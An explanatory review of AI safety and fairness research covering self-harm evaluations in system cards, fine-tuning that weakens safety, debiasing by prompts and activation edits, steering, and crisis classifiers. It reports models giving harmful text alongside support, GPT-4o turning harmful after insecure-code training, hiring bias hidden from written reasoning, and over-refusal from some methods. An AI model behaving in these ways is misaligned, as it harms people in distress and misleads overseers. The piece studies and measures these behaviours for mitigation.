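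Multiplying the scores suits self-harm better than adding them. Transluce found models that, in the same reply, urged a person to seek support and wrote the harmful text the person wanted. If the scores were added, the supportive part could make up for some of the harm. When they are multiplied, the combined score is 0 whenever the safety score is 0.

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intention was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. When the intention was plainly malicious, safe replies were over one point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

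That last result is partly built into the scale, which scores a flat refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2. Ratings from outside reviewers are better evidence, because the reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy. They compared the two models on 2,000 prompts from the set, all about illicit behaviour, and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. The study doesn't give a simple count of refused safe requests, but helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly, so there is no sign that the extra safety came from answering less.

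The prompts covered illicit activity, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not self-harm. The method improved safety on malicious requests for hateful content, which is relevant to the most explicit kind of representational harm, but any benefit for people in distress is an extrapolation. Some of the policy would also need to change for conversations about suicide. OpenAI's rules on wrongdoing tell the model to disengage politely from a user who clearly intends harm, whereas the *Model Spec* says a model shouldn't quit a conversation about suicide.

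### OpenAI's update of October 2025

OpenAI's best-known work on self-harm compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an October 2025 update. Before the update, OpenAI prepared detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and what the model should and shouldn't do in them. Mental health experts reviewed the guides, wrote ideal replies and rated the model's answers.

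In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of replies from the new version of GPT-5 as acceptable, up from 77% for the August version. The failure rate fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI also reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, based on 630 responses.

These two results have different baselines, so they support each other less than they seem to. GPT-4o was an older model that differed from GPT-5 in much more than its training on distress, so the clinicians' comparison can't isolate the effect of the new guides. A 52% reduction also shows little about how many bad answers remain, since the rate could have fallen from 20% to about 10% or from 60% to about 29%.

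The choice of test cases may also exaggerate the gain. OpenAI builds its difficult tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If an old and a new model each fail in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones, then on a test built entirely from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's tests are not that extreme, and selection can't easily explain a gain as large as the one for mental health (below), but it may account for some of the improvement.

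### Scores for later models

OpenAI published related figures in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025). Both give the percentage of replies without content that OpenAI's policies forbid, a narrower standard than the one used for the 77% and 91% figures. "Mental health" here means delusions, psychosis and mania.

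| Test | August GPT-5, October card | October GPT-5, October card | August GPT-5, November card | October GPT-5, November card | GPT-5.1 Instant, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

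Both cards include the same two versions of GPT-5, but the six-point gain on self-harm intent in the October card is absent from the November card. The other three gains remain. OpenAI may have changed the test cases or the grader between the cards, and either change would be enough to move a score by a few points. The gain on mental health therefore looks robust, unlike the one on self-harm intent.

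GPT-5.1 Instant then did worse than the October model. It failed about twice as often on mental health (11.7% compared with 5.6%) and about four times as often on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, improved on mental health, but its score fell from its predecessor's 88.3% to 83.9% on hateful content and from 97.6% to 93.6% on self-harm prompts with images. Training that made the models more conversational may have undone some earlier work, though OpenAI doesn't identify a cause.

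A month later, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Progress hasn't been steady since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, includes results from conversations with a simulated user, in which OpenAI counts every reply and not only the last. The share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable replies became three times as common. The two models scored almost the same on the fixed self-harm test, at 93.7% and 93.4%. That test alone would not have revealed the decline, although OpenAI saw no matching increase in unacceptable replies in its trials with real users.

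OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in simulated conversations and when the danger emerged only from context. Astra also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for several later models, including GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and test cases change. The 96.7% and 90.1% scores can be compared because they come from the same card. The difference between 91% in 2025 and 93.4% in 2026 does not measure progress.

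### What a company's own test can prove

When a company runs two models through the same test at the same time, a clear difference in their scores shows that one follows the company's standard more closely on those cases. This comparison is useful, particularly for catching a decline before release, but it can't show that the standard is right or that people in distress are better off.

Another weakness of OpenAI's October 2025 figures is that the company uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to measure it. A model could learn to produce the features that the grader checks for without becoming much better at recognising who is in danger. The clinicians' ratings help to catch this, since people might reject an answer that an automated grader passed. Graders also sometimes mark acceptable replies as unsafe, as OpenAI found when it examined GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm images by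 hand.

An outside test can produce different results from a developer's own. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better on OpenAI's self-harm measure than either version of GPT-5. In Stamatis and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to high-risk questions more than twice as often as GPT-5. The two tests measure different things, and the exact versions may differ, so both results could be right. Someone who had read only OpenAI's system card would have had no reason to suspect the increase in direct answers.

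Scores for avoiding forbidden content should also be reported alongside over-refusal scores. The Astra card covers both, which makes it better in this respect than the 2025 cards. Companies have little reason to invent unflattering results, so those results deserve more trust than the successes they report. OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are therefore among the more credible findings in these cards.

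### Does post-training explain the reversal in hiring?

Several later models slightly favoured applicants with Black names, whereas GPT-3.5 had favoured those with White names. Two research teams suspect that post-training overcorrected for bias. This is plausible because Hofmann and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can change how models respond to explicit mentions of race.

Other explanations fit the hiring results equally well. Newer models learned from newer text, which may contain more discussion of hiring discrimination, including descriptions of the experiments that researchers now repeat on models. Some of that text came from earlier chatbots. Comparing GPT-3.5 with later models can't separate these causes, because pre-training and post-training both changed.

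OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card describes a bias test of more than 600 prompts in which a user gives a typically male or female name and makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about the same as GPT-5.1 Thinking. The test covers gender but not race, and it compares finished models, so it doesn't show how each stage of training affects bias.

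Researchers could give the same paired applications to one model after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning. Some open models, including the Allen Institute's OLMo family, have public versions from each stage. A model fresh from pre-training doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" instead of asking for a decision. If the gap between demographic groups changed direction only after post-training, that would be strong evidence that post-training caused the change.

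The study would need to be large. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's gap to within about 0.3 percentage points. If the errors at two stages were independent, the margin for the change in the gap between stages would be about √2 × 0.3, or 0.4 points. A study of this size could detect a change of two or three points, like the one between GPT-3.5 and some later models, but not a change of a quarter of a point.

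To find which part of post-training causes the overcorrection, researchers could then remove the examples about fairness and retrain the model, or give the reward model identical hiring decisions with different applicant names and see whether its scores change. If the reward model scored "yes" higher for Black applicants than for equally qualified White ones, developers would have a specific source of the overcorrection to fix.

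### When later training weakens safety

Companies often train a finished model further on their own data so that it writes in their style or handles their kind of task. This can undo earlier safety training even when the new data look harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and the models then complied with harmful requests considerably more often. Training on a small number of harmful examples increased compliance much more.

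Maini and colleagues saw a similar effect when their models learned school mathematics after safety training. The original training rewards safe replies, but the later data usually contain few or none, so nothing maintains that behaviour as the model changes. Refusals may also be easy to lose because they are shallow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites work that found refusal training brittle and often dependent on surface patterns.

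Further training can also create faults with no obvious connection to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of these answers were dangerous suggestions to a user who had said only that they were bored. The self-harm recommendations in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* also came from further training on ordinary-looking data. A company that adapts a model for tutoring or customer service therefore has to rerun the self-harm tests on its own version instead of relying on the original developer's scores.

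Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data, about 3% of the total, made versions of Llama substantially safer. When they added too many, the models began to refuse safe requests that resembled dangerous ones.

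## Prompts and internal edits without retraining

People who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. If its weights are public, they can also change what it computes while it answers.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

Early results with prompts were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or offer someone a job. They varied the person's age, gender and race, which produced 9,450 questions, and put them to Claude 2.0. Their discrimination score is based on the log odds of a "yes", where p is its probability:

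log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The score is roughly the log odds of a "yes" for one group minus the log odds for a 60-year-old white man, so equal treatment gives a score of 0. If the white man's chance of a "yes" is 50%, a score of 1 means the other group's chance is 73%.

Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding, removed most of these differences. But each case it decided was only about a paragraph long and contained little besides demographic details that might affect the decision.

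Later tests have been less encouraging. Hirota and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, write stories for users who had attached a photograph. Adding an instruction not to judge people by race, gender or other physical characteristics only lowered the gender score from 27.32 to 25.22 on their 0-to-100 scale. The model may not have applied the instruction to choices such as inventing a nurse character for a female user, which do not explicitly judge anyone.

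Prompts can also lower measured bias by making a model more hesitant to answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, tested several prompts on BBQ's questions about gender, nationality and religion. A short instruction to avoid bias raised Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy from 59% to 83% on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, but lowered it from 85% to 69% on questions where the passage gave the answer. Llama 3.1-8B gained 21 points on the ambiguous questions and lost five on the others.

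The same instruction can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer again and make sure the answer was unbiased. On BBQ questions with added text designed to provoke biased answers, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 35% to 76%, but Mistral 7B's fell from 47% to 39%. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked in a published study will work on a different model.

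### How realistic details bring bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias prompts still work under more realistic hiring conditions. They gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

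These instructions seemed to work with short prompts, where gaps between groups were about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points.

Mistral Small 24B's gap by race grew from 2 to 11 points. When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it, so the cause remains unclear.

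Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap by race, but the gap returned when the researchers added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. Reading the written reasoning would not have alerted an employer to the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

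Taking names off résumés didn't solve the problem either. When anonymised résumés mentioned an alumni group, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

### Finding a direction and neutralising it

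Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. To find the direction for race, researchers average a model's activations over many prompts about Black people, do the same for White people, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference to length 1 to get the direction v.

For any new activation x, the dot product x·v, called its projection, measures how far x lies along that direction. The edit moves the projection to a neutral value, m:

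x′ = x − ((x·v) − m)v

Here m is the average projection, halfway between the averages for the two groups. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), x = (3, 4) and m = 2:

x·v = (3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5

x′ = (3, 4) − (5 − 2)(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) − (1.8, 2.4) = (1.2, 1.6)

The new projection is (1.2 × 0.6) + (1.6 × 0.8) = 2, as intended. A second activation, (−1, 2), has a projection of 1. The edit changes it to (−0.4, 2.8), whose projection is also 2. The two activations no longer differ along v, but they still differ at right angles to it, so the model keeps the other information that distinguishes them.

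A simpler edit sets the projection to 0, which would change the first activation to (0, 0). If projections normally cluster around 2, a value of 0 may be far from what the model usually computes. In early trials, zeroing left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers, though Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small still could. Karvonen and Marks therefore used the midpoint. They also rescaled the direction so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate it.

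The edit for race and gender was applied at every layer and every position in the text. Its directions were calculated from Tamkin and colleagues' short decision cases instead of from résumés, so the hiring tests also measured whether the edit works on unfamiliar material.

### What the edit achieved

The edit worked much better than the prompts. In four open-weight models, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps linked to colleges, even though the direction for race came from material that never mentioned those colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, and that they represent inferred and stated race in similar ways.

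The edit didn't achieve this by making the models accept or reject everyone. In settings where a model was already unbiased, the overall share of applicants it accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost to general ability, measured with the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, depended on the model:

| Model | Points lost | Score with the edit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% | 73.2% |
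| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% | 79.9% |

A loss of a tenth of a point is negligible, but an operator might choose another model to avoid a loss of nearly four. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

The study compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, and it didn't test sexual orientation. Its prompts typically lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so the developer of a closed model could apply it, but a company that rents the model can't.

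### Editing individual neurons

Lin and colleagues change individual neurons instead of shifting a whole direction. A neuron here is a single number in the activation that enters the model's final layer. They first look for words that lead the model to predict a person's group with unjustified confidence. For Llama 3.1, these included "nurturing" and "cheerleader" for gender. They measure this confidence with entropy, which is highest when the model gives every group the same probability. A 50–50 split between male and female has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits.

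They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to the skew by raising its value in small steps from zero to its actual level and adding up the effects. They hold the neurons that contribute most at a constant value. In a second version, they work in reverse and look for neurons that make the model choose different descriptions for different groups.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B. On WinoBias, where a model fills in a pronoun in a sentence about an occupation, Llama 3.2 chose the stereotyped pronoun 96% of the time before the edit. The second version of the edit reduced this to 52%, close to the ideal of 50%. But on StereoSet's gender items, Llama 3.1 still preferred the stereotype about 70% of the time, down from 77%.

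The edit lowered the Llama models' accuracy on BBQ's clarified questions by two to five points, less than some prompts did. But on Llama 3.2, the short anti-bias instruction had a slightly higher average across ambiguous and clarified questions (75.9%) than either version of the edit (75.2% and 74.0%).

Lin and colleagues also point out that a model too damaged to use language would look almost perfectly unbiased because it would answer at random. IG², an older neuron-editing method, came close to this on Llama 3.2. It nearly eliminated the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pronouns, but the model then filled 13% of the blanks with something other than these pronouns. A bias score therefore means little without a test of whether the model still works.

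### Strengthening a model's own corrections

Zhang and colleagues look for neurons that help a model avoid bias, while Lin and colleagues look for neurons that cause it. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a column in the parameter tables that control how a model relates one part of a text to another. For each social category, they take ten questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it answered without one. They select neurons that behave consistently within each set but differently between the two.

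These neurons make up less than 2% of the parameters in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Switching them off reduced Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 71% to 5%, and that of both Llama models to below 3%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons reduced accuracy by only about a tenth.

It is less clear that these neurons specifically counteract stereotypes. Naming either person on an ambiguous question counts as a mistake, so the neurons may simply help a model respond that the question can't be answered. Switching them off also reduced performance on other tasks by about a third.

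The researchers then trained only these neurons, so the method is a light form of retraining. They trained on questions from BBQ, so the scores of 97% to 98% on other BBQ questions are unsurprising. On a separate test of implicit bias, the improvement ranged from 2 points for Mistral to 9 for Llama 3.1. General ability rose slightly in all three models. But asking Llama 3 to answer again without bias worked slightly better on the implicit bias test than training its neurons did.

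In preliminary experiments with this kind of training, models learned to refuse when the training data left out clarified questions. When the researchers trained every parameter, accuracy on BBQ approached 100%, but general ability fell to about 30%.

This study is also one of the few to include sexual orientation, along with age, gender, disability, nationality and physical appearance. Neurons found with gender questions had the strongest effect on other categories, while those found with questions on sexual orientation or nationality had the weakest. A method that reduces gender bias may therefore reduce bias against gay people less than its average score suggests.

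### Correcting only when a stereotype is near

Changing every answer to prevent occasional bias can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this side effect with a small add-on that switches on only when the input resembles a known stereotype. The model's original parameters stay fixed, but the add-on needs training.

The training data pairs each of 3,953 gender stereotypes with a fair alternative. For example, the stereotype that women lack technical competence is paired with a statement that competence depends on individual skill. During training, a stereotype is inserted into the prompt, and the add-on is penalised if the stereotype changes the model's predictions. The add-on is also trained so that the model responds to the stereotype as it would to the fair alternative.

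Acmite modestly reduced gender bias on most measures in Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, Phi's score fell from 59.1 to 55.6 and Llama's from 63.4 to 59.4. But Llama's accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 84.2% to 80.9%, and Phi became slightly less accurate on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

The switch helps limit such losses. Phi scored 69.2% on a test of everyday physical reasoning when the add-on ran all the time. With the switch, it scored 76.9%, almost the same as the original model, because the add-on ran on only 9% of the questions.

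The switch may also miss the cases that matter most in hiring, because a résumé with a woman's name doesn't resemble a stereotype, even if the name changes the model's decision. Lan and colleagues didn't test hiring decisions, and they covered only men and women.

### Having the model revise its answer

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One is individuation, which means looking for details about a person instead of judging them by their group. Another is imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype. The researchers turned each technique into three steps and had models learn it from examples in the prompt, train on it, or use it to revise their own answers.

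The two methods that used revision, one with training and one without, had the best average ranks across five bias tests on all three models, which ranged from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Training alone helped much less. All five techniques performed about equally well, which suggests that checking the answer matters more than the choice of technique.

Models that revised their answers kept their scores on reasoning tests, whereas some competing methods reduced bias only by making the model much worse at reasoning. Training on gender alone also reduced bias in other categories by up to 14.8%. The main drawback of revision is that the model has to answer twice. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well on bias tests.

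The table compares the internal edit used by Karvonen and Marks with the four methods from 2026.

| Method | What changes | Models | Groups tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Race and gender directions at every layer | Four open models, 12 to 27 billion parameters | Black and White, men and women | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Lin and colleagues | Selected neurons before the final layer | Three open models, 3 to 8 billion | Gender, nationality, profession, religion | 2 to 5 points on clarified BBQ questions in Llama models |
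| Zhang and colleagues | Training of selected neurons | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion | Six categories, including sexual orientation | Some retraining |
| Lan and colleagues | A trained add-on that switches on near stereotypes | Three open models, 4 to 8 billion | Men and women | Up to 3.2 points on school mathematics |
| Raj and colleagues | The model's first answer, sometimes after training | Three open models, 8 to 70 billion | Nine categories, including sexual orientation | A second answer each time |

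Only Karvonen and Marks tested their method on realistic decisions about people. The other four studies mainly used fixed tests of stereotyping, which are weak evidence of how a model makes such decisions.

### Steering away from several harms at once

Researchers can also steer a model's activations away from harmful content. They average the activations for safe and unsafe examples separately, find the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, and shift new activations in that direction. But a shift that makes a model safer on one subject can make it less safe on another.

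Adding several safe directions to a model's activations at once can weaken the effect of each. Suppose the safe direction for self-harm is a = (1, 0) and the safe direction for violence is b = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, but they partly oppose each other, since a·b = −0.6. Adding b therefore moves the activation 0.6 in the unsafe direction for self-harm. Adding both moves it by a + b = (0.4, 0.8), which is only 0.4 in each safe direction, compared with 1 when either is added alone.

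In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to coordinate the directions for seven kinds of harm, including self-harm and hate. Their method, CAM-Steer, estimates how strongly a prompt involves each kind by comparing its activation with the safe and unsafe averages. It combines the directions, giving more weight to the riskier kinds, and then rotates the activation towards the combined direction without changing its length. The rotation is larger when the estimated risk is higher.

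The table shows how often Llama 3.1-8B responded safely to harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. There were 200 requests in each category.

| Steering method | Self-harm | Hate | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| CAA, which adds a fixed direction | 89.5% | 79.0% | 87.1% |
| SafeSteer, given the correct category | 89.0% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| K-Steering, guided by a classifier | 70.0% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
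| CAM-Steer | 97.0% | 90.5% | 92.7% |

CAM-Steer cut unsafe replies about self-harm from 27 to 6 out of 200. K-Steering made replies about hate safer but increased unsafe replies about self-harm from 27 to 60. Its average result still improved, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this increase. Conflicting directions may be the reason, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

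CAM-Steer's success seems to depend more on how it moves the activation than on how it weights the categories. On Llama, giving every category equal weight reduced its average from 92.7% to 90.1%, while replacing the rotation with ordinary addition reduced it to 83.6%.

CAM-Steer raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses from 83.3% to 88.9% on prompts that combined two to five kinds of harm, while simple addition lowered it to 81.7%. CAM-Steer also had the highest average on the third model, Gemma-2 9B. All three are small open-weight models.

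Simple addition also caused more over-refusal than CAM-Steer. On a set of safe requests that can look dangerous, Llama scored 85% with simple addition and 96% with CAM-Steer. The set doesn't include conversations with people in distress, so developers would need to test whether steering makes a model withdraw from such people before using it in a product they turn to for help. Operators more often rely on system prompts than on steering for those conversations.

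### What a doctor or counsellor might lose

An edit that removes information about identity suits hiring, because an applicant's race and gender should never affect the decision. But a doctor may need to know that a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant, and a counsellor needs to understand why a teenager's parents threw him out after he came out as gay. The edit removes this information too. In the worked example, it changed projections of 5 and 1 both to 2, whether or not the difference between them was relevant to the task.

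It is unclear how much useful information the edit removes in practice. The words remain in the prompt, and a model may represent pregnancy or family rejection separately from the direction the edit neutralises. Karvonen and Marks didn't intend to erase the concepts of race and gender, and they expect a model to keep general associations, such as the stereotype linking nurses with caregiving. But they didn't test a task in which identity should change the answer. A small loss on MMLU is weak evidence about such tasks, because an average over many subjects could easily hide a serious loss on a few medical questions.

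Hirota and colleagues distinguish responding to what is known about a user from guessing other things based on their appearance. Matching a character's pronouns to the user's apparent gender can be legitimate, but giving women less technical explanations is stereotyping. A counsellor's chatbot needs to make the same distinction when a gay user describes distress.

A prompt can state this distinction, for example by telling the model to consider a patient's sex only when it is clinically relevant. An activation edit of this kind is more reliable, but it can't make the distinction because it makes the same subtraction every time. Acmite's switch doesn't fully solve this, since it responds to a resemblance to stereotypes and not to the user's needs. It might switch on when a woman describes a manager who says women are too emotional to lead, even though her gender matters to that conversation.

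Researchers could test for this loss with two sets of medical and counselling cases, one where identity should change the answer and one where it shouldn't. A good edit would preserve the differences in the first set and remove them from the second. The benchmark on difference awareness already applies this idea to other subjects. Until someone runs such a test, activation edits are easier to justify in a tool that only screens job applications than in one that also talks to patients.

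## Classifiers, crisis messages and system instructions

Companies also put safeguards around a model so that a person in danger may still get help when the model misjudges a message. When a classifier detects signs of suicide risk, they can show a crisis banner, block the model's reply or hand the conversation to another model. They can also put guidance for such conversations in the system prompt.

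ChatGPT combines several of these layers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that conflict with the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions.

Anthropic's crisis classifier scans conversations on claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, and flags possible suicidal ideation, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A banner then offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or other services in their country. ThroughLine, which has a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the list of services. Anthropic's description doesn't include the classifier's recall or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many people at risk never see the banner.

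### Why most alarms are false

Precision is especially low for a classifier that scans every message, because so few messages show any risk. Suppose that 0.05% of messages show suicide risk. A classifier catches 95% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (its false-alarm rate). In a million messages:

- 500 show risk, and the classifier catches 475 of them.
- 999,500 show no risk, and the classifier flags 9,995 of them.

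Precision is therefore 475 ÷ (475 + 9,995), or about 4.5%. Fewer than one alarm in 20 is true. In general, if p is the share of messages that show risk and f is the false-alarm rate,

precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is this small, lowering the false-alarm rate f improves precision far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while cutting f to 0.1% would raise it to 32%.

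False alarms also build up for each user. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sending several messages also gives someone at risk more chances to be noticed, but this helps less than it would if the classifier's misses were independent. A person who only hints at how they feel will probably hint every time, and the classifier may miss every message for the same reason.

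### A fast filter and a slower check

Companies can reduce false alarms by running a cheap, fast classifier on every message and a slower model only on the messages it flags. The slower model can read the whole conversation, which helps it distinguish a student who says they are "dying" of embarrassment from someone who is suicidal. The mental health app Ash also has a two-layer system.

Suppose the slower check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. The table shows the results for the same million messages. The last row uses a looser filter, which catches 99% of the messages that show risk but flags 5% of the others.

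| Set-up | Cases caught, out of 500 | False alarms | Precision | Messages the slower model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 0 |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 451 | 500 | 47% | 10,470 |
| Looser filter, then slower check | 470 | 2,499 | 16% | 50,470 |

With the second check, nearly half the alarms are correct, and the expensive model reads only about 1% of the messages. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless messages falls from 63% to about 5%, but the system misses 24 more cases. A looser filter catches most of those cases, but it requires five times as much checking and raises five times as many false alarms.

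The real benefit is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but they may well misclassify the same messages. The slower model also cannot catch cases that the filter missed, because it never receives them.

### What to do after an alarm

Such low precision is tolerable for a banner, which people who aren't at risk can ignore. But at 4.5% precision, sending the police to every flagged user would mean about 21 visits to people who weren't at risk for each visit to someone who was. It might also discourage people from talking about suicide, since some already hide their thoughts for fear of a police visit. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing users' privacy, although its reviewers could report users who posed an imminent threat to others.

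A crisis banner is easy to add partly because it doesn't change the model's reply. This means a person can see a helpline number and harmful text on the same screen.

Blocking stops a harmful reply only if the classifier detects it. OpenAI acknowledged that some content got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was, and began adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones, and someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a blocked reply as a rejection.

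Rerouting lets a flagged conversation continue with a safer model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations this way. A user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though not from the model they chose.

Rerouting works only if the second model is better at the subject. According to Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Fable 5, the company's apps pass a request to the latest Opus model and notify the user when classifiers detect subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. This rerouting doesn't cover self-harm, and extending it might not have helped, because that Opus model scored lower than Fable 5 in Anthropic's simulated claude.ai conversations about suicide and self-harm.

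### Measures for minors

Companies differ on whether teenagers should use their chatbots. OpenAI allows them to and gives them stronger safeguards. It long specified one ideal behaviour for all users, but as ChatGPT grew, it began adding protections for users it knew to be under 18. In August 2025 it announced plans for parental controls and was exploring ways for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact, with their parents' oversight.

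Anthropic requires claude.ai users to be adults and to confirm this when they open an account. If a user mentions being a minor, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Developers who serve minors through Anthropic's API must follow additional rules.

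Both approaches depend on knowing who is young, so a teenager who never mentions their age gets the adult version of either product. Under Anthropic's rule, a 15-year-old who gives their age while describing self-harm could also lose the account soon afterwards. The company may have good reasons to exclude minors, but closing the account of someone in crisis without connecting them to other help would be a form of withdrawal.

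### Carrying warning signs forward

Safeguards can weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

Anthropic tested whether its newer models can recover when a conversation has already gone wrong. The test used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor, and the model being tested continued from the middle. This is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written already. Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

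A new conversation creates a different problem because the model may no longer have access to earlier warning signs. Someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts one evening might open a new chat the next day and ask for help finding a home for their dog, a request that doesn't look dangerous on its own.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries to deal with this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should use it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context better within a single conversation.

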